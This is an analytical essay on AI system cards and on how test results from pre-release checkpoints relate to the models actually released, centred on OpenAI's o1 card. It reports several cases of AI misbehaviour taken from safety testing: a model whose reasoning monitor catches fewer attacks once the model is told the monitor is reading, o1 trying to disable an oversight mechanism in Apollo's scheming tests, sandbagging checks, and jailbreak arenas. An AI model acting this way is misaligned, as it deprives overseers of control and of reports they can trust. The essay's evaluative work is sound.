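# When the Model Tested Is Not the Model Released: Evaluated Checkpoints and Deployed Models in Frontier System Cards

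## What is a system card, and which versions of a model exist before release?

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model, describing the safety tests it ran and its conclusions about the model's risks. "Model card", "model report" and "safety card" mean much the same thing. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publish such documents regularly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for writing them, notes that companies cite the test results to support important claims about how risky a model is.

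A developer may keep training a model while tests run, so the tested version can differ from the one released to the public. An early example is in OpenAI's system card for o1, a December 2024 model that reasons at length before answering. The card's *Scope of testing* section lists a "near-final checkpoint" alongside the release version. Whether such a difference matters depends on what changed between the versions and what the developer wants the test to prove.

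### From a test score to a decision to release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives an idea of what system cards usually contain. Anthropic assesses what the model can do in areas such as software engineering, then tests its safeguards, honesty, effect on users' wellbeing, conduct when using software tools, and alignment (whether it pursues the aims its developer intended).

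The tests that bear most directly on release measure dangerous abilities, and a developer compares the results with its safety policy, a separate document. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such a policy. Nine of them use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives a "novice" with basic training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools of 2021 did. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before it deploys the model. Critical covers qualitatively new dangers, such as enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel pathogen, and requires safeguards even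 during development.

Nobody is going to give novices a pathogen to see how far they get, so developers test stand-ins. For GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026, OpenAI used four sets of questions about laboratory work, and took an "indicative threshold" for each from the performance of human experts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has these results:

| Test for the High level | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
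|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended (errors in published protocols) | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds, one of them only after OpenAI counted every refusal as a success. OpenAI also suspects that two of the tests have become too easy to remain very useful. It decided to treat Astra as High as a precaution. Concluding that a model has reached a threshold, as OpenAI did here, is called a rule-in. On four harder biology tests, Astra scored below the indicative thresholds for Critical, and OpenAI concluded that it need not treat the model as Critical in biology, which is called a rule-out.

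A rule-out needs stronger evidence than a rule-in. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, but it may also mean that the model refused, that the testers used a weaker version, or that they did not try hard enough. Trying to get a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools or further training, is called elicitation. OpenAI calls its evaluations a lower bound on what Astra could do. A rule-in can rest mostly on a few convincing successes. OpenAI placed Astra at Critical in cybersecurity after the model, among other things, found unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and turned one of them into a working attack within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security lab, saw Astra solve 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware (34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol) but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI therefore based the classification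 on a judgement of mixed evidence, not a formula.

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum's overview of practice among the large developers, describes an approach that takes less work, in which the developer compares the new model with an older one it has already judged safe enough to release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, concludes overall that the model does not advance the frontier of capability beyond the company's most capable model. Such a comparison also depends on which version of the second model is used. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at their launch.

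After the classification, OpenAI decides whether the safeguards are good enough. For Astra, staff wrote an internal Safeguards Report, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation that drew on it, and the leadership made the decision. The public card summarizes the report but omits details that might help an attacker.

### From pre-training to the served system

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts little by little. During pre-training, the model learns from large collections of text, mostly by predicting what comes next, and gains its general knowledge and much of its raw ability. Tests at this stage can be misleading because, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, testers may learn little from a benchmark before fine-tuning, the further training that prepares the model for use.

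Post-training is everything that comes after this initial learning. It shapes how the model reasons, follows instructions and refuses requests. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good attempts, so that the model learns to try different strategies and notice its own mistakes. Post-training can therefore improve a model's test performance as well as change how it behaves with users. It can also build safeguards into the model's weights. For example, OpenAI included new protections for users under 18 in Astra's post-training.

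Throughout training, the developer saves many copies of the weights, called checkpoints or snapshots. Some belong to side branches, such as a helpful-only model, which is a version without training to refuse harmful requests. Developers use it to measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. Cards also contrast "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation" results, from before and after the developer applied safety training or other safeguards. These labels are hard to interpret without knowing which safeguards they refer to.

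A single reported finding can rest on several checkpoints. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's description of a check for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance in tests. Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts from the final snapshot, a helpful-only snapshot and two partly trained snapshots, and found no explicit sandbagging "by Opus 4.6". The name here covers four sets of weights, of which Anthropic released one to the public.

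The differences between versions should shrink towards the end of development. OpenAI uses "near-final checkpoint" for a version it saved shortly before the release version and then trained somewhat further. A release candidate is the version a developer plans to release unless the final tests reveal a problem, in which case the developer may train it further. The released model is the exact set of weights users get on the release date.

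Users interact with the served system rather than the weights alone. This system combines the released model with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's text), filters, tools, routing that decides which model answers a request, and a budget of computing time. A developer can change anything in this list except the model in an afternoon, without any training. OpenAI runs Astra with classifiers that screen for harmful requests and a separate monitor that checks for misbehaviour whenever the model uses tools. It switched such production safeguards off for its main jailbreak tests, in which attackers try to talk a model out of refusing, but left the protections for teenagers on when it tested those protections. Both sets of results appear in the same card under the name "Astra".

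### Four kinds of mismatch

The most obvious kind of pre-release version is one with earlier weights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tested pre-release checkpoints of Astra and measured 57.8% on its virology test. OpenAI reported 55.78% on what appears to be the same set of questions. SecureBio left refused questions out of its calculation and OpenAI did not, so the gap between the two scores doesn't measure how much the model changed.

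The tested and released models can also differ in their safeguards. In 2026, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has additional safeguards that block tasks in high-risk domains such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. A biology score from Mythos 5 reflects what the underlying model knows, but it is very little help in judging what a user can get out of Fable 5.

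The configuration can differ while weights and safeguards stay the same. GPT-5.5 Pro is GPT-5.5 with a setting that uses extra parallel computing power when answering. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats results from the ordinary version as "strong proxies" for Pro, and tests Pro separately where it judges that the setting could materially affect the risk. System prompts can also change how a model behaves. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the company's chat site than through the programming interface without a system prompt, because the site's system prompt included safety instructions.

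Finally, a model can change after its release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is dated 9 July. Four weeks later, OpenAI introduced a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday chats in *GPT-5.6* (2026), a supplement on the August updates. Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and ChatGPT Work kept the old version, as OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* confirms. Two different models were then in service under one name, and the supplement distinguishes them by month. The July results came from a model with different weights from the August chat model.

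A single evaluation can have more than one of these mismatches. SecureBio tested checkpoints of Astra that were earlier than the release, and it ran its capability tests with OpenAI's production classifiers off.

### Capability, propensity and safeguards

How much a mismatch matters depends on the kind of claim the test supports. A capability claim is about what a model can do when someone makes a serious effort to elicit it. A propensity claim is about what the model tends to do of its own accord. A safeguard claim is about how well refusals, filters and monitors hold when a user, or the model itself, works against them.

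One experiment on Astra tested propensity, capability and a safeguard. OpenAI set up a decoy data store that Astra was not supposed to attack. Astra seldom attacked it unprompted, which is a finding about propensity. The researchers then told it to attack, and some attempts succeeded, which showed capability. They wanted to know whether a monitoring model that read only Astra's written reasoning would notice the successful attacks. At first it caught all of them. After the researchers told Astra in a short message that such a monitor was reading its reasoning, the monitor caught substantially fewer, although nobody had asked Astra to hide anything. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every one. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the message was enough to change the safeguard's result.

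Capability may well be less sensitive to late training. A last round of refusal training could change how often a model shares its knowledge of virology without changing the knowledge itself. An earlier checkpoint would then support a claim about the released model's knowledge but be a poor guide to its refusals. But a last round of training in reasoning or tool use could also raise capability, so a result doesn't necessarily hold for another version just because it came from a capability test. The conditions under which it does hold must be argued separately. Policies mostly set their thresholds by capability. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as METR quotes it, requires developers to define their risk tiers in terms of capabilities and allows them to add propensities.

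### The inference from test to safety claim

In one of the tests used to rule out Critical capability in biology, OpenAI gave Astra part of an unpublished data set on how well three bat coronaviruses enter cells through the receptors of different mammals, and asked it to predict the rest. Astra scored 0.42 and a helpful-only version scored 0.45. The indicative threshold for Critical was 0.75.

Those numbers support a claim about safety only if three things are true. First, the scores reflect the real ability of the versions tested, which depends on good elicitation and on the task being a fair stand-in for designing a dangerous virus. (OpenAI grants that the task is less directly relevant to the threat than the problem it stands for.) Second, what is true of those versions is also true of the released model. Third, the released model's limits, together with the safeguards in the served system,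 keep the risk acceptable given who will have access.

The middle step, from tested version to released model, is a carry-over claim, meaning a statement that results obtained on one version also hold for another. OpenAI's "strong proxies" makes this claim fairly explicitly. Often the claim is left unstated because the card uses one name for both versions. OpenAI was stricter about a web browser that Astra attacked. Astra broke into it after 29 hours, and the supervising experts then found that this build lacked some of the security protections of the shipped product. They had Astra adapt its attack to the official release rather than argue that the result carried over. The adaptation took another 12 hours.

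Engineers call an argument that lays out every such step a safety case. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting, and regulators of nuclear plants and railways have long worked with them. System cards often serve as safety cases in practice, since the public has little else from which to judge why a developer thought a release acceptable. They include the evidence and the conclusion, but the reasoning between the two is frequently thin, so readers have to reconstruct it, including the carry-over claims.

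To judge a carry-over claim, readers need to know which versions it connects. This requires a chain of custody, a checkable record that links the version tested, the version named in the card and the version served to users. McCaslin and colleagues give a short example of how such a record could begin. For an invented system, "Apex 2.7", they list a near-final version and a final version, each with a time stamp, and state that the final one is identical to the public release. This would tell readers which versions to compare, though they would still be taking the developer's word that the final version and the release are identical.

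## Which version of o1 did OpenAI's system card describe?

OpenAI's system card for o1 mainly covers two versions. The company tested refusals, jailbreaks, hallucinations and multilingual performance on the version it released on 5 December 2024, but it tested for dangerous capabilities on a near-final checkpoint. Readers could not tell this from the original card. OpenAI explained it two weeks later, after launching another version of o1, and parts of the explanation are inconsistent with the rest of the card.

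### The o1-preview card of September 2024

OpenAI had already tested a near-final version in September, when it released o1-preview, an early form of o1, and a smaller model called o1-mini. Despite its title, the *OpenAI o1 System Card* of 12 September 2024 covers these two models. OpenAI assessed them for four kinds of catastrophic risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN). Model autonomy includes a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself out of the company's control or improve itself. The Preparedness Framework then had four risk levels, Low, Medium, High and Critical, and OpenAI could release a model only if it rated Medium or below with its safeguards in place.

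OpenAI told readers that the "o1-preview" in these tests was a near-final model with safety training, and that the final model had shown "slight further improvements" on several of them. The researcher Luca Righetti also noted that most of the scores came from the near-final version. Where OpenAI saw a notable difference, it gave the final model's score as well:

| Test | Near-final o1-preview | Final o1-preview |
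|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges, high-school level | 26.7% | 43.0% |
| Hacking challenges, college level | 0% | 0% |
| Hacking challenges, professional level | 2.5% | 7.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing faults in real software) | 28.4% | 41.4% |
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in laboratory protocols) | 73.1% | 81% |

Some of these differences were larger than "slight" suggests. The final model solved almost 50% more software tasks than the near-final one, and OpenAI itself described a "nontrivial uplift" in the passages on individual tests. It still kept its ratings of Low for cybersecurity and autonomy, Medium for CBRN and persuasion, and Medium overall. Readers who doubted that decision could compare both sets of results.

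In some of the jailbreak tests, human testers wrote most of their attacks against earlier versions of o1-preview and o1-mini. OpenAI then ran the same attacks against o1-preview and found that it resisted them better than the earlier versions had in most categories.

### The disappointing scores of 5 December

OpenAI released o1 itself on 5 December. In the original PDF of the o1 card (2024), it gave o1 the same four ratings as o1-preview. What surprised readers was that the finished model often did worse than its own preview on the preparedness tests, the ones OpenAI uses to rate catastrophic risk:

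| Preparedness test | o1 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges, high-school level | 46.0% | 50% |
| Hacking challenges, college level | 13.0% | 25% |
| Hacking challenges, professional level | 13.0% | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 40.9% | 41.3% |
| MLE-bench (at least a bronze medal in a machine-learning competition, ten attempts) | about 24% | 37% |
| BioLP-Bench (errors in laboratory protocols) | 33–34% | 36% |

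The pattern had exceptions. The two models did about equally well on a harder form of ProtocolQA, and o1 did slightly better on open-ended questions about practical laboratory knowledge. But o1 did worse than o1-preview at hacking and machine learning, which was surprising because it was newer and had cost more to train. OpenAI attributed the hacking results to o1-preview following instructions better.

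Part of o1's deficit came from the way OpenAI set up the comparison. In a note in the persuasion chapter, OpenAI mentioned that the o1-preview results in the new card came from the final, deployed checkpoint and no longer from the near-final one. The o1 results, however, came from a near-final checkpoint, so the table compares a finished o1-preview with an unfinished o1. Between the two near-final versions, o1 leads on SWE-bench Verified by 40.9% to 28.4%, though this comparison is rough because the September figure came from 477 of the 500 tasks. Even a rough comparison is impossible for the hacking challenges, because OpenAI had changed its method in the meantime, and the final o1-preview went from 0% to 25% on the college-level challenges without any change to the model.

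OpenAI described the tested o1 as "a near-final, post-mitigation model" in one sentence on page 15 of the PDF, in the introduction to the preparedness tests. In September, it had added in the same sentence that the final model was somewhat better, and had then given scores for the final model. In December, it left out that addition and gave no preparedness scores for the released o1. It gave only a general warning that results for the model in production might differ because of "final parameters, system prompt, and other factors". It didn't identify the version used for the refusal and jailbreak tests.

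### Roon's explanation and Mowshowitz's critique

On the day of the release, the technology analyst Dylan Patel concluded from these benchmarks that o1 was worse than o1-preview in many ways. He suspected that OpenAI had stored the model's weights at too low a precision, or had cut its thinking time to make it more usable. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" replied that OpenAI hadn't run some of the benchmarks on the release version. Roon wrote that the released o1 should do better than the checkpoint that produced the machine-learning scores, and that it wasn't clear why the company had not communicated this better. In another thread, roon attributed the low preparedness results to an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions.

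Someone asked why OpenAI didn't test the current version and revise the card. Roon answered that rapid progress meant the company had to write more and more cards, and that the preparedness tests were meant to certify that a model isn't dangerous, not to show off its abilities. But a score from a weaker checkpoint can lead evaluators to wrongly rule out a dangerous capability in the released model, even though a safety test doesn't need the most flattering score.

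Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, collected these exchanges in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (2024) and made the most detailed criticism of the card. He had finished a first draft assuming that the scores belonged to the released o1. In that draft he refused to believe the autonomy results, because people who used o1 found it clearly better than o1-preview. He rewrote the piece after realizing that OpenAI had tested another version.

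His main criticism was that the card OpenAI published with o1, and under its name, described a substantially weaker model, even though the testing was meant to check o1 for dangerous capabilities before release. He also thought OpenAI had made too little effort to elicit the model's capabilities. Many of the preparedness scores seemed unreasonably low to him, even for an earlier checkpoint. He called the cybersecurity results obsolete and uninformative.

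Mowshowitz assumed that OpenAI had repeated the preparedness tests on the final o1 before confirming the ratings, but he wanted the company to say so. On the morning of 11 December he sent OpenAI a draft and asked which parts of the card reflected the full o1 or o1 pro, a more powerful version, and how the company would handle this in future. By the afternoon of 13 December he had received no substantive answer.

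Mowshowitz would not have been surprised if o1 deserved a Medium in more categories, though a High would have surprised him. OpenAI's rules at the time allowed it to release a model rated Medium, so correcting a mistaken Low in cybersecurity to Medium would not have stopped the launch. He worried more that testing an old checkpoint with weak elicitation could lead OpenAI to rate a later model Medium when it was really High, and so to release a model that its rules should have blocked.

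### The new o1 of 17 December and the section added on 19 December

OpenAI launched an improved o1 on 17 December. Two days later it added the section "Scope of testing" to the card, which is in the web version (OpenAI, 2024) but not in the original PDF. There it named the two checkpoints, "o1-near-final-checkpoint" and "o1-dec5-release", and assigned the tests to them:

| Tests | Version, according to the added section | Rating they supported |
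|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | o1-near-final-checkpoint | Low |
| CBRN | o1-near-final-checkpoint | Medium |
| Persuasion | o1-near-final-checkpoint | Medium |
| Model autonomy | o1-near-final-checkpoint | Low |
| External red teaming (attacks and probing by outside testers) | o1-near-final-checkpoint | No separate rating |
| Refusals, jailbreaks, hallucinations, bias | o1-dec5-release | None |
| Safety of the chain of thought (the model's written reasoning) | o1-dec5-release | None |
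| Multilingual performance | o1-dec5-release | None |

All four ratings therefore rest on versions that OpenAI did not release on 5 December. They draw on tests of both the near-final checkpoint and a "pre-mitigation" o1, which had gone through different post-training and lacked the launched model's safety training. Outside experts tried to get the pre-mitigation version to help design new chemical and biological weapons, and judged 22 of 34 attempts Medium risk and 12 Low. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group rated the pre-mitigation model first, then gave the model with safety training the same levels "to err on the side of caution".

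OpenAI didn't apply that caution to every part of the assessment. For radiological and nuclear weapons, a subcategory of CBRN, it rated the safety-trained o1 Low because the model refused every prompt that experts had rated Medium or High. This result depends on refusals, but according to the card, it came from the near-final checkpoint. OpenAI reported refusal results for the released model elsewhere in the card, but for different questions.

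The table also omits OpenAI's tests of whether o1 would obey its system message when instructions from a business customer or a user conflicted with it. These tests have their own heading, separate from the safety evaluations, and the added section doesn't assign them to either checkpoint.

OpenAI described the training between the near-final checkpoint and the later releases as incremental. It improved how o1 followed instructions and kept to required formats, but didn't change the base model (the model before post-training). OpenAI had "determined" that its earlier results still applied. This conflicts somewhat with the hacking results, because OpenAI had blamed o1's low score there on poor instruction-following, which the later training improved. By OpenAI's own account, the released o1 would probably have scored higher, though OpenAI gave no figure for how much.

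The new section also left the status of the 17 December model unclear. In a footnote, OpenAI said the card covered only the two named checkpoints, not that model or any future update. But in the main text, OpenAI described improvements between the near-final checkpoint and "the releases thereafter", in the plural, so it may have meant its carry-over claim to include the 17 December model. By the time readers learned which versions OpenAI had tested, the company had already launched a newer one.

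On the web page, OpenAI also rewrote the PDF's account of o1's safeguards and added that it had trained the model with deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model to reason through written safety rules before it answers. It left the ratings and the o1 scores quoted above unchanged. The page still has "Updated: December 5, 2024" at the top, although a footnote dates the new section to 19 December and one reference has an access date of 21 December. Someone who relied on the date at the top would mistake the revised card for the one OpenAI published at launch.

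### What Mowshowitz got wrong

Mowshowitz was right about the preparedness tests, but he applied roon's explanation to almost the whole card. He wrote that o1 showed no improvement on the refusal tests because OpenAI had not tested o1. He hoped that the real o1 did better against jailbreaks than the checkpoint, which had done poorly, and he presumed that o1 had also come to hallucinate less late in training. According to the added section, OpenAI ran the refusal, jailbreak and hallucination tests on o1-dec5-release.

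The disappointing scores therefore belonged to the model that people were using on 5 December, not to an earlier checkpoint. On a difficult set of harmful requests, the released o1 responded safely 92% of the time, compared with 93.4% for o1-preview. On the requests in that set about non-violent crime, o1 scored 86.6% and o1-preview 96.1%. The released model was also a little more likely to refuse harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. These differences are mostly small, and both models did far better than the older GPT-4o on the harmful requests.

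The jailbreak result is more confusing because the comparison with o1-preview differs between editions of the card. StrongReject tests how safely a model responds to the most effective tenth of known jailbreak techniques. In the PDF, o1 scored 0.72 and o1-preview 0.84, which is the "substantial backsliding" that Mowshowitz noticed. The web version also gives 0.72 for o1 but lists o1-preview at 0.66, which makes o1 an improvement. The September card also had 0.84 for o1-preview. OpenAI may have corrected a mistake or rerun the test on a different version of o1-preview, but it gave no explanation with the new figure. The safest conclusion is that the released o1 scored 0.72 and that it is uncertain whether it did better or worse than o1-preview.

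Mowshowitz made the opposite mistake about METR. He found its strong results alarming and presumed that it had tested the final o1. OpenAI had written in the PDF that METR received "an earlier checkpoint", and METR staff confirmed that they had tested neither the released o1 nor o1 pro. He also complained that OpenAI had not said in the card that the card was out of date, although the sentence on page 15 at least disclosed the near-final model.

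His errors about refusals and jailbreaks were hard to avoid, since he couldn't tell from the PDF which version OpenAI had used. They also show why it isn't enough to admit that "some" tests used an earlier version. Readers will apply the admission to the wrong results, and may excuse weaknesses that the released model has.

### The 0.17% deception rate

OpenAI used GPT-4o to look for deception in o1's chain of thought and final answers, and reported that this monitor flagged 0.17% of "o1's responses" as deceptive. But a few sentences earlier, OpenAI wrote that it had run the monitor on 100,000 artificial prompts "with o1-preview completions", meaning answers written by o1-preview. It had also measured the monitor's accuracy, 92%, on o1-preview's answers. In the section added on 19 December, OpenAI wrote that it ran the chain-of-thought tests on o1-dec5-release, but it left the sentence about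 o1-preview unchanged.

In the September card, OpenAI reported 811 deceptive cases among 102,443 chains of thought from o1-preview, or 0.79%. Oddly, the December card gives exactly the same total, but with 180 deceptive cases.

There are two plausible explanations. OpenAI may have given the same prompts to o1, obtained one answer to each, and forgotten to update the sentence about o1-preview when it reused the September text. The totals would then match because the prompts were the same, and the fall from 0.79% to 0.17% would be a real difference between the models. Or OpenAI may have reclassified the old o1-preview answers with a different monitor or different definitions, in which case the 0.17% would not be a measurement of o1. The categories did change between the two cards. The later card dropped "unintentional hallucinations" and "overconfident answers" and added "hallucinated policies"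 (cases where the model invents a rule and withholds information because of it).

A leftover sentence is perhaps the simpler explanation, but the card doesn't confirm it. The sample conversations don't help either, because OpenAI labels the reasoning in them "o1 CoT", the same label it used for o1-preview in September. Until OpenAI clarifies the point, the 0.17% should not count as a measurement of the released o1.

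Another test in the same chapter did use o1-preview, and OpenAI said so. In ChatGPT, a separate model summarizes the chain of thought for users. OpenAI had found that this summarizer introduced disallowed content in only 0.06% of o1-preview's answers. Because o1 launched with the same summarizer, OpenAI argued that the earlier result was indicative for o1 too. OpenAI properly explained why it applied the result to o1, but the use of o1-preview contradicts its blanket statement that the chain-of-thought tests used o1-dec5-release.

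### What the outside testers received

OpenAI had published METR's access dates for o1-preview. METR received an early version on 26 August 2024 and the model called o1-preview on 3 September. It tested until 9 September, three days before the release. OpenAI gave no dates or checkpoint name for o1.

According to the added section, external red teaming used o1-near-final-checkpoint, and METR's results appear in the external red teaming chapter. But OpenAI also wrote in that chapter that red teamers had "various snapshots" of o1 between October and early December, with different amounts of training and safeguards. So METR's "earlier checkpoint" may have been the near-final one or an older one.

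METR gave the model multi-step tasks in a virtual environment. Its performance depended heavily on the scaffold, the software that passes a model its task and carries out the actions it chooses. With a simple scaffold, o1 seemed to do worse than a model already available to the public. METR then adapted the scaffold, for instance by having o1 choose among six options at each step, and o1 reached about the level of humans who had two hours for each task.

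METR didn't consider this an upper bound. It estimated that about 70% of the remaining failures were likely spurious, caused by problems such as misused tools and not by a real limit on the model's abilities. OpenAI had not told METR which tool formats it had trained the model on. Mowshowitz took the 70% as a sign that large gains would come easily. METR staff were more cautious, because their definition of "spurious" was broad and small efforts could fix roughly half of such failures on earlier models.

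METR tested a pre-release version of o1, so neither it nor OpenAI had tested the final model for autonomy. Mowshowitz had contrasted METR's strong results, supposedly from the final o1, with OpenAI's weak ones from an old checkpoint. The difference more likely comes from the tasks and scaffolds each organization used, which strengthens his complaint about elicitation, though the contrast no longer supports his point about versions.

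Apollo Research, which studies the risk of deceptive AI, tested o1 for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of the developer or user. It gave o1 a goal, told it to pursue that goal at all costs, and then let it discover that its developers wanted something else. In one such test, o1 tried to switch off an oversight mechanism in 5% of cases. The version matters because these results concern what the model tends to do as well as what it can do. In the appendix to the web version, the model in Apollo's transcripts is called "o1-redteam", which doesn't match the name of either checkpoint in the added section. It may be another name for the near-final checkpoint or a third version. The card doesn't report a repeat of Apollo's tests on o1-dec5-release.

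OpenAI also let people attack o1 in an online arena run by Gray Swan, a security company. About 6% of attempts to get harmful text succeeded, compared with roughly 3.5% for GPT-4o. OpenAI attributed the difference to o1's longer and more detailed answers once an attacker got past its refusals. If the added section is right, these attacks were on the near-final checkpoint, which OpenAI didn't release, while the standard jailbreak tests were on the released version.

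The US and UK AI safety institutes tested "a version of the o1 model" before deployment. OpenAI kept this vague wording in the web version of the card, even after naming the two checkpoints, when it could have specified the version. It did not include the institutes' results in the card. Mowshowitz hoped that both institutes had been able to test the released version properly.

The card contains even less information about o1 pro. Neither of the named checkpoints is o1 pro, and the web version contains no results under that name. OpenAI did write that its evaluations "pertain to the full family of o1 models", which could include o1 pro on a generous reading. But it made no specific argument for o1 pro, though it later made one for GPT-5.5 Pro, and Mowshowitz's question about who, if anyone, had tested o1 pro remained unanswered.

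## How often do developers report tests on earlier versions, and why?

OpenAI kept testing unreleased checkpoints after o1. It reports at least one such test in each of four cards for models it released in 2025: the *o3-mini System Card* (2025), the *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), the *o3 and o4-mini System Card* and the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). But it ran more of its dangerous-capability tests than before on the released version or a release candidate. It gave the earlier versions mainly to testers such as red teamers, human raters and outside organizations.

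| Model and date | Version in OpenAI's own tests | Version outside testers used | Tests repeated or run on the release version | OpenAI's wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, 31 January 2025 | Launched version for most tests, near-final checkpoint for two human persuasion studies | Near-final checkpoint | All tests except red teaming and the two persuasion studies | "small incremental post training improvements" |
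| GPT-4.5, 27 February 2025 | Checkpoints from training and early post-training, then the launched model | METR: an earlier checkpoint | Automated preparedness tests | "a final automated eval sweep on the launched model" |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | Intermediate checkpoints, then launch candidates | Early checkpoints and launch candidates (METR: earlier checkpoints) | Automated preparedness tests, on the launch candidates | "near final OpenAI o3 and o4-mini checkpoints" |
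| GPT-5 (thinking model), 7 August 2025 | Near-final version for deception monitoring, otherwise not stated | Microsoft: several checkpoints. SecureBio: versions labelled 13 and 26 July | Not stated | "across multiple checkpoints" |

The practice extends beyond that year and beyond OpenAI. SecureBio tested pre-release checkpoints of GPT-6 Astra in 2026, and Anthropic looked for sandbagging in four snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6.

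OpenAI became less explicit about which versions it tested between January and August 2025. The o3-mini card listed the checkpoints near the front and said which tests were run on which. The GPT-4.5 and o3 cards replaced that list with a sentence about a final round of automated tests. The GPT-5 card has neither, so readers have to collect remarks about versions from the descriptions of individual tests.

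### o3-mini and its two named checkpoints

OpenAI published the o3-mini card six weeks after adding the missing explanation to the o1 card, and this time it included the explanation from the start. Under *Scope of testing*, OpenAI named two versions, "o3-mini-near-final-checkpoint" and the launched o3-mini. It used the near-final version for red teaming and two persuasion studies with human raters, and wrote that all other evaluations were on the final model. It determined that its risk recommendations still held because the two versions had the same base model and differed only by small post-training improvements.

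This was a real advance on o1, whose four risk ratings all rested on unreleased versions. The hacking, biology and coding scores under the name o3-mini came from the checkpoint that was final on 31 January. (OpenAI also ran several of these tests on a version without safety training, so "all other evaluations" is a little too broad.)

Red teamers typed a request and got three anonymous answers side by side, from GPT-4o, o1 and the near-final o3-mini. The models could browse the web and run code. The red teamers tried to provoke harmful answers on subjects such as hacking, bioterrorism and phishing, and OpenAI counted only conversations in which at least one answer seemed unsafe. The red teamer who had the conversation, other red teamers and an outside data-labelling company each rated the answers. They rated the near-final o3-mini safer than GPT-4o in 73% to 83% of comparisons, depending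 on the group of raters, and about as safe as o1.

OpenAI calls this model "o3-mini" in the results table. Elsewhere in the card, that name means the launched version unless OpenAI notes otherwise. The text before the table includes such a note, but anyone who copies the numbers into a comparison of models will probably leave it out.

The near-final version also went into Gray Swan's public jailbreaking arena on 4 January, 27 days before the release. Attackers succeeded in 3.6% of attempts, compared with 1.9% for o1 and 4.0% for GPT-4o. Both exercises test refusals, which late post-training can easily change. OpenAI did run its standard jailbreak tests on the launched model and found it about as resistant as o1-mini, but those tests use known attacks and can't adapt to a new model as a person can.

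The persuasion studies were more directly relevant to the release. OpenAI lists four persuasion tests. In two, the model tries to manipulate GPT-4o into donating money or saying a particular word in a simulated game, so the human studies must be the other two. One compares the model's arguments with human replies on ChangeMyView, an online forum where people invite others to dispute their opinions, and the other measures how persuasive the model's short political texts are.

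OpenAI rated o3-mini Medium for persuasion, partly because it "does not outperform top human writers". That finding depends on a comparison with human writing, so it very likely came from the near-final version. Under the rules of the time, a High rating after safeguards were applied would have blocked the release. A small amount of extra post-training probably didn't turn an average persuader into an exceptional one. Still, OpenAI could easily have checked this by comparing both checkpoints' scores on the two automated games, and it reports no such comparison.

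### GPT-4.5 and the reuse of old attacks

Four weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-4.5. It reused attacks from the red teaming of two recent systems, o3-mini and deep research (its tool for web research), instead of doing a new round of human red teaming. OpenAI said models still did badly enough on these attacks for the results to be informative. GPT-4.5 gave safe answers to 51% of the o3-mini set and 46% of the deep research set.

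Recorded attacks largely solve the problem of versions, because a developer can run them on any checkpoint, including the released one, without recruiting people again. However, the attackers may have written them against a different model than the one being tested. On one set, o3-mini answered safely 26% of the time, compared with 50% for GPT-4o and 63% for o1. OpenAI had expected this because the attackers developed that set against o3-mini alone.

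People attacking GPT-4.5 directly might have found weaknesses that these sets missed, so its 51% could be too high. It's hard to estimate by how much, because attacks aimed at one model are only sometimes much harder for that model than for others. The second set was originally for deep research, yet deep research scored 67% on it, almost as high as the best model.

OpenAI also dropped the human persuasion studies. The persuasion chapter for GPT-4.5 contains only the two automated games with GPT-4o. OpenAI wrote that it was reconsidering its approach because real-world persuasion also depends on things like repeated exposure and how widely someone distributes the material. The change removed one of the two kinds of test for which the o3-mini card still reported results from a near-final checkpoint, though OpenAI didn't present it as a solution to the version problem.

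For the remaining preparedness tests, OpenAI said it ran automated tests throughout training and on early post-trained checkpoints, then again on the launched model. It labels the results "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation" but doesn't name the checkpoints, so readers have to assume that the post-mitigation scores come from the launched model.

A mismatch was also less worrying for GPT-4.5 than for o1. OpenAI found that GPT-4.5 did worse than o1, o3-mini and deep research on most preparedness tests. Even if late training had improved it somewhat, it would probably still have trailed systems already available to the public, whereas a model that leads the field doesn't have this margin.

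### Results pooled across several checkpoints

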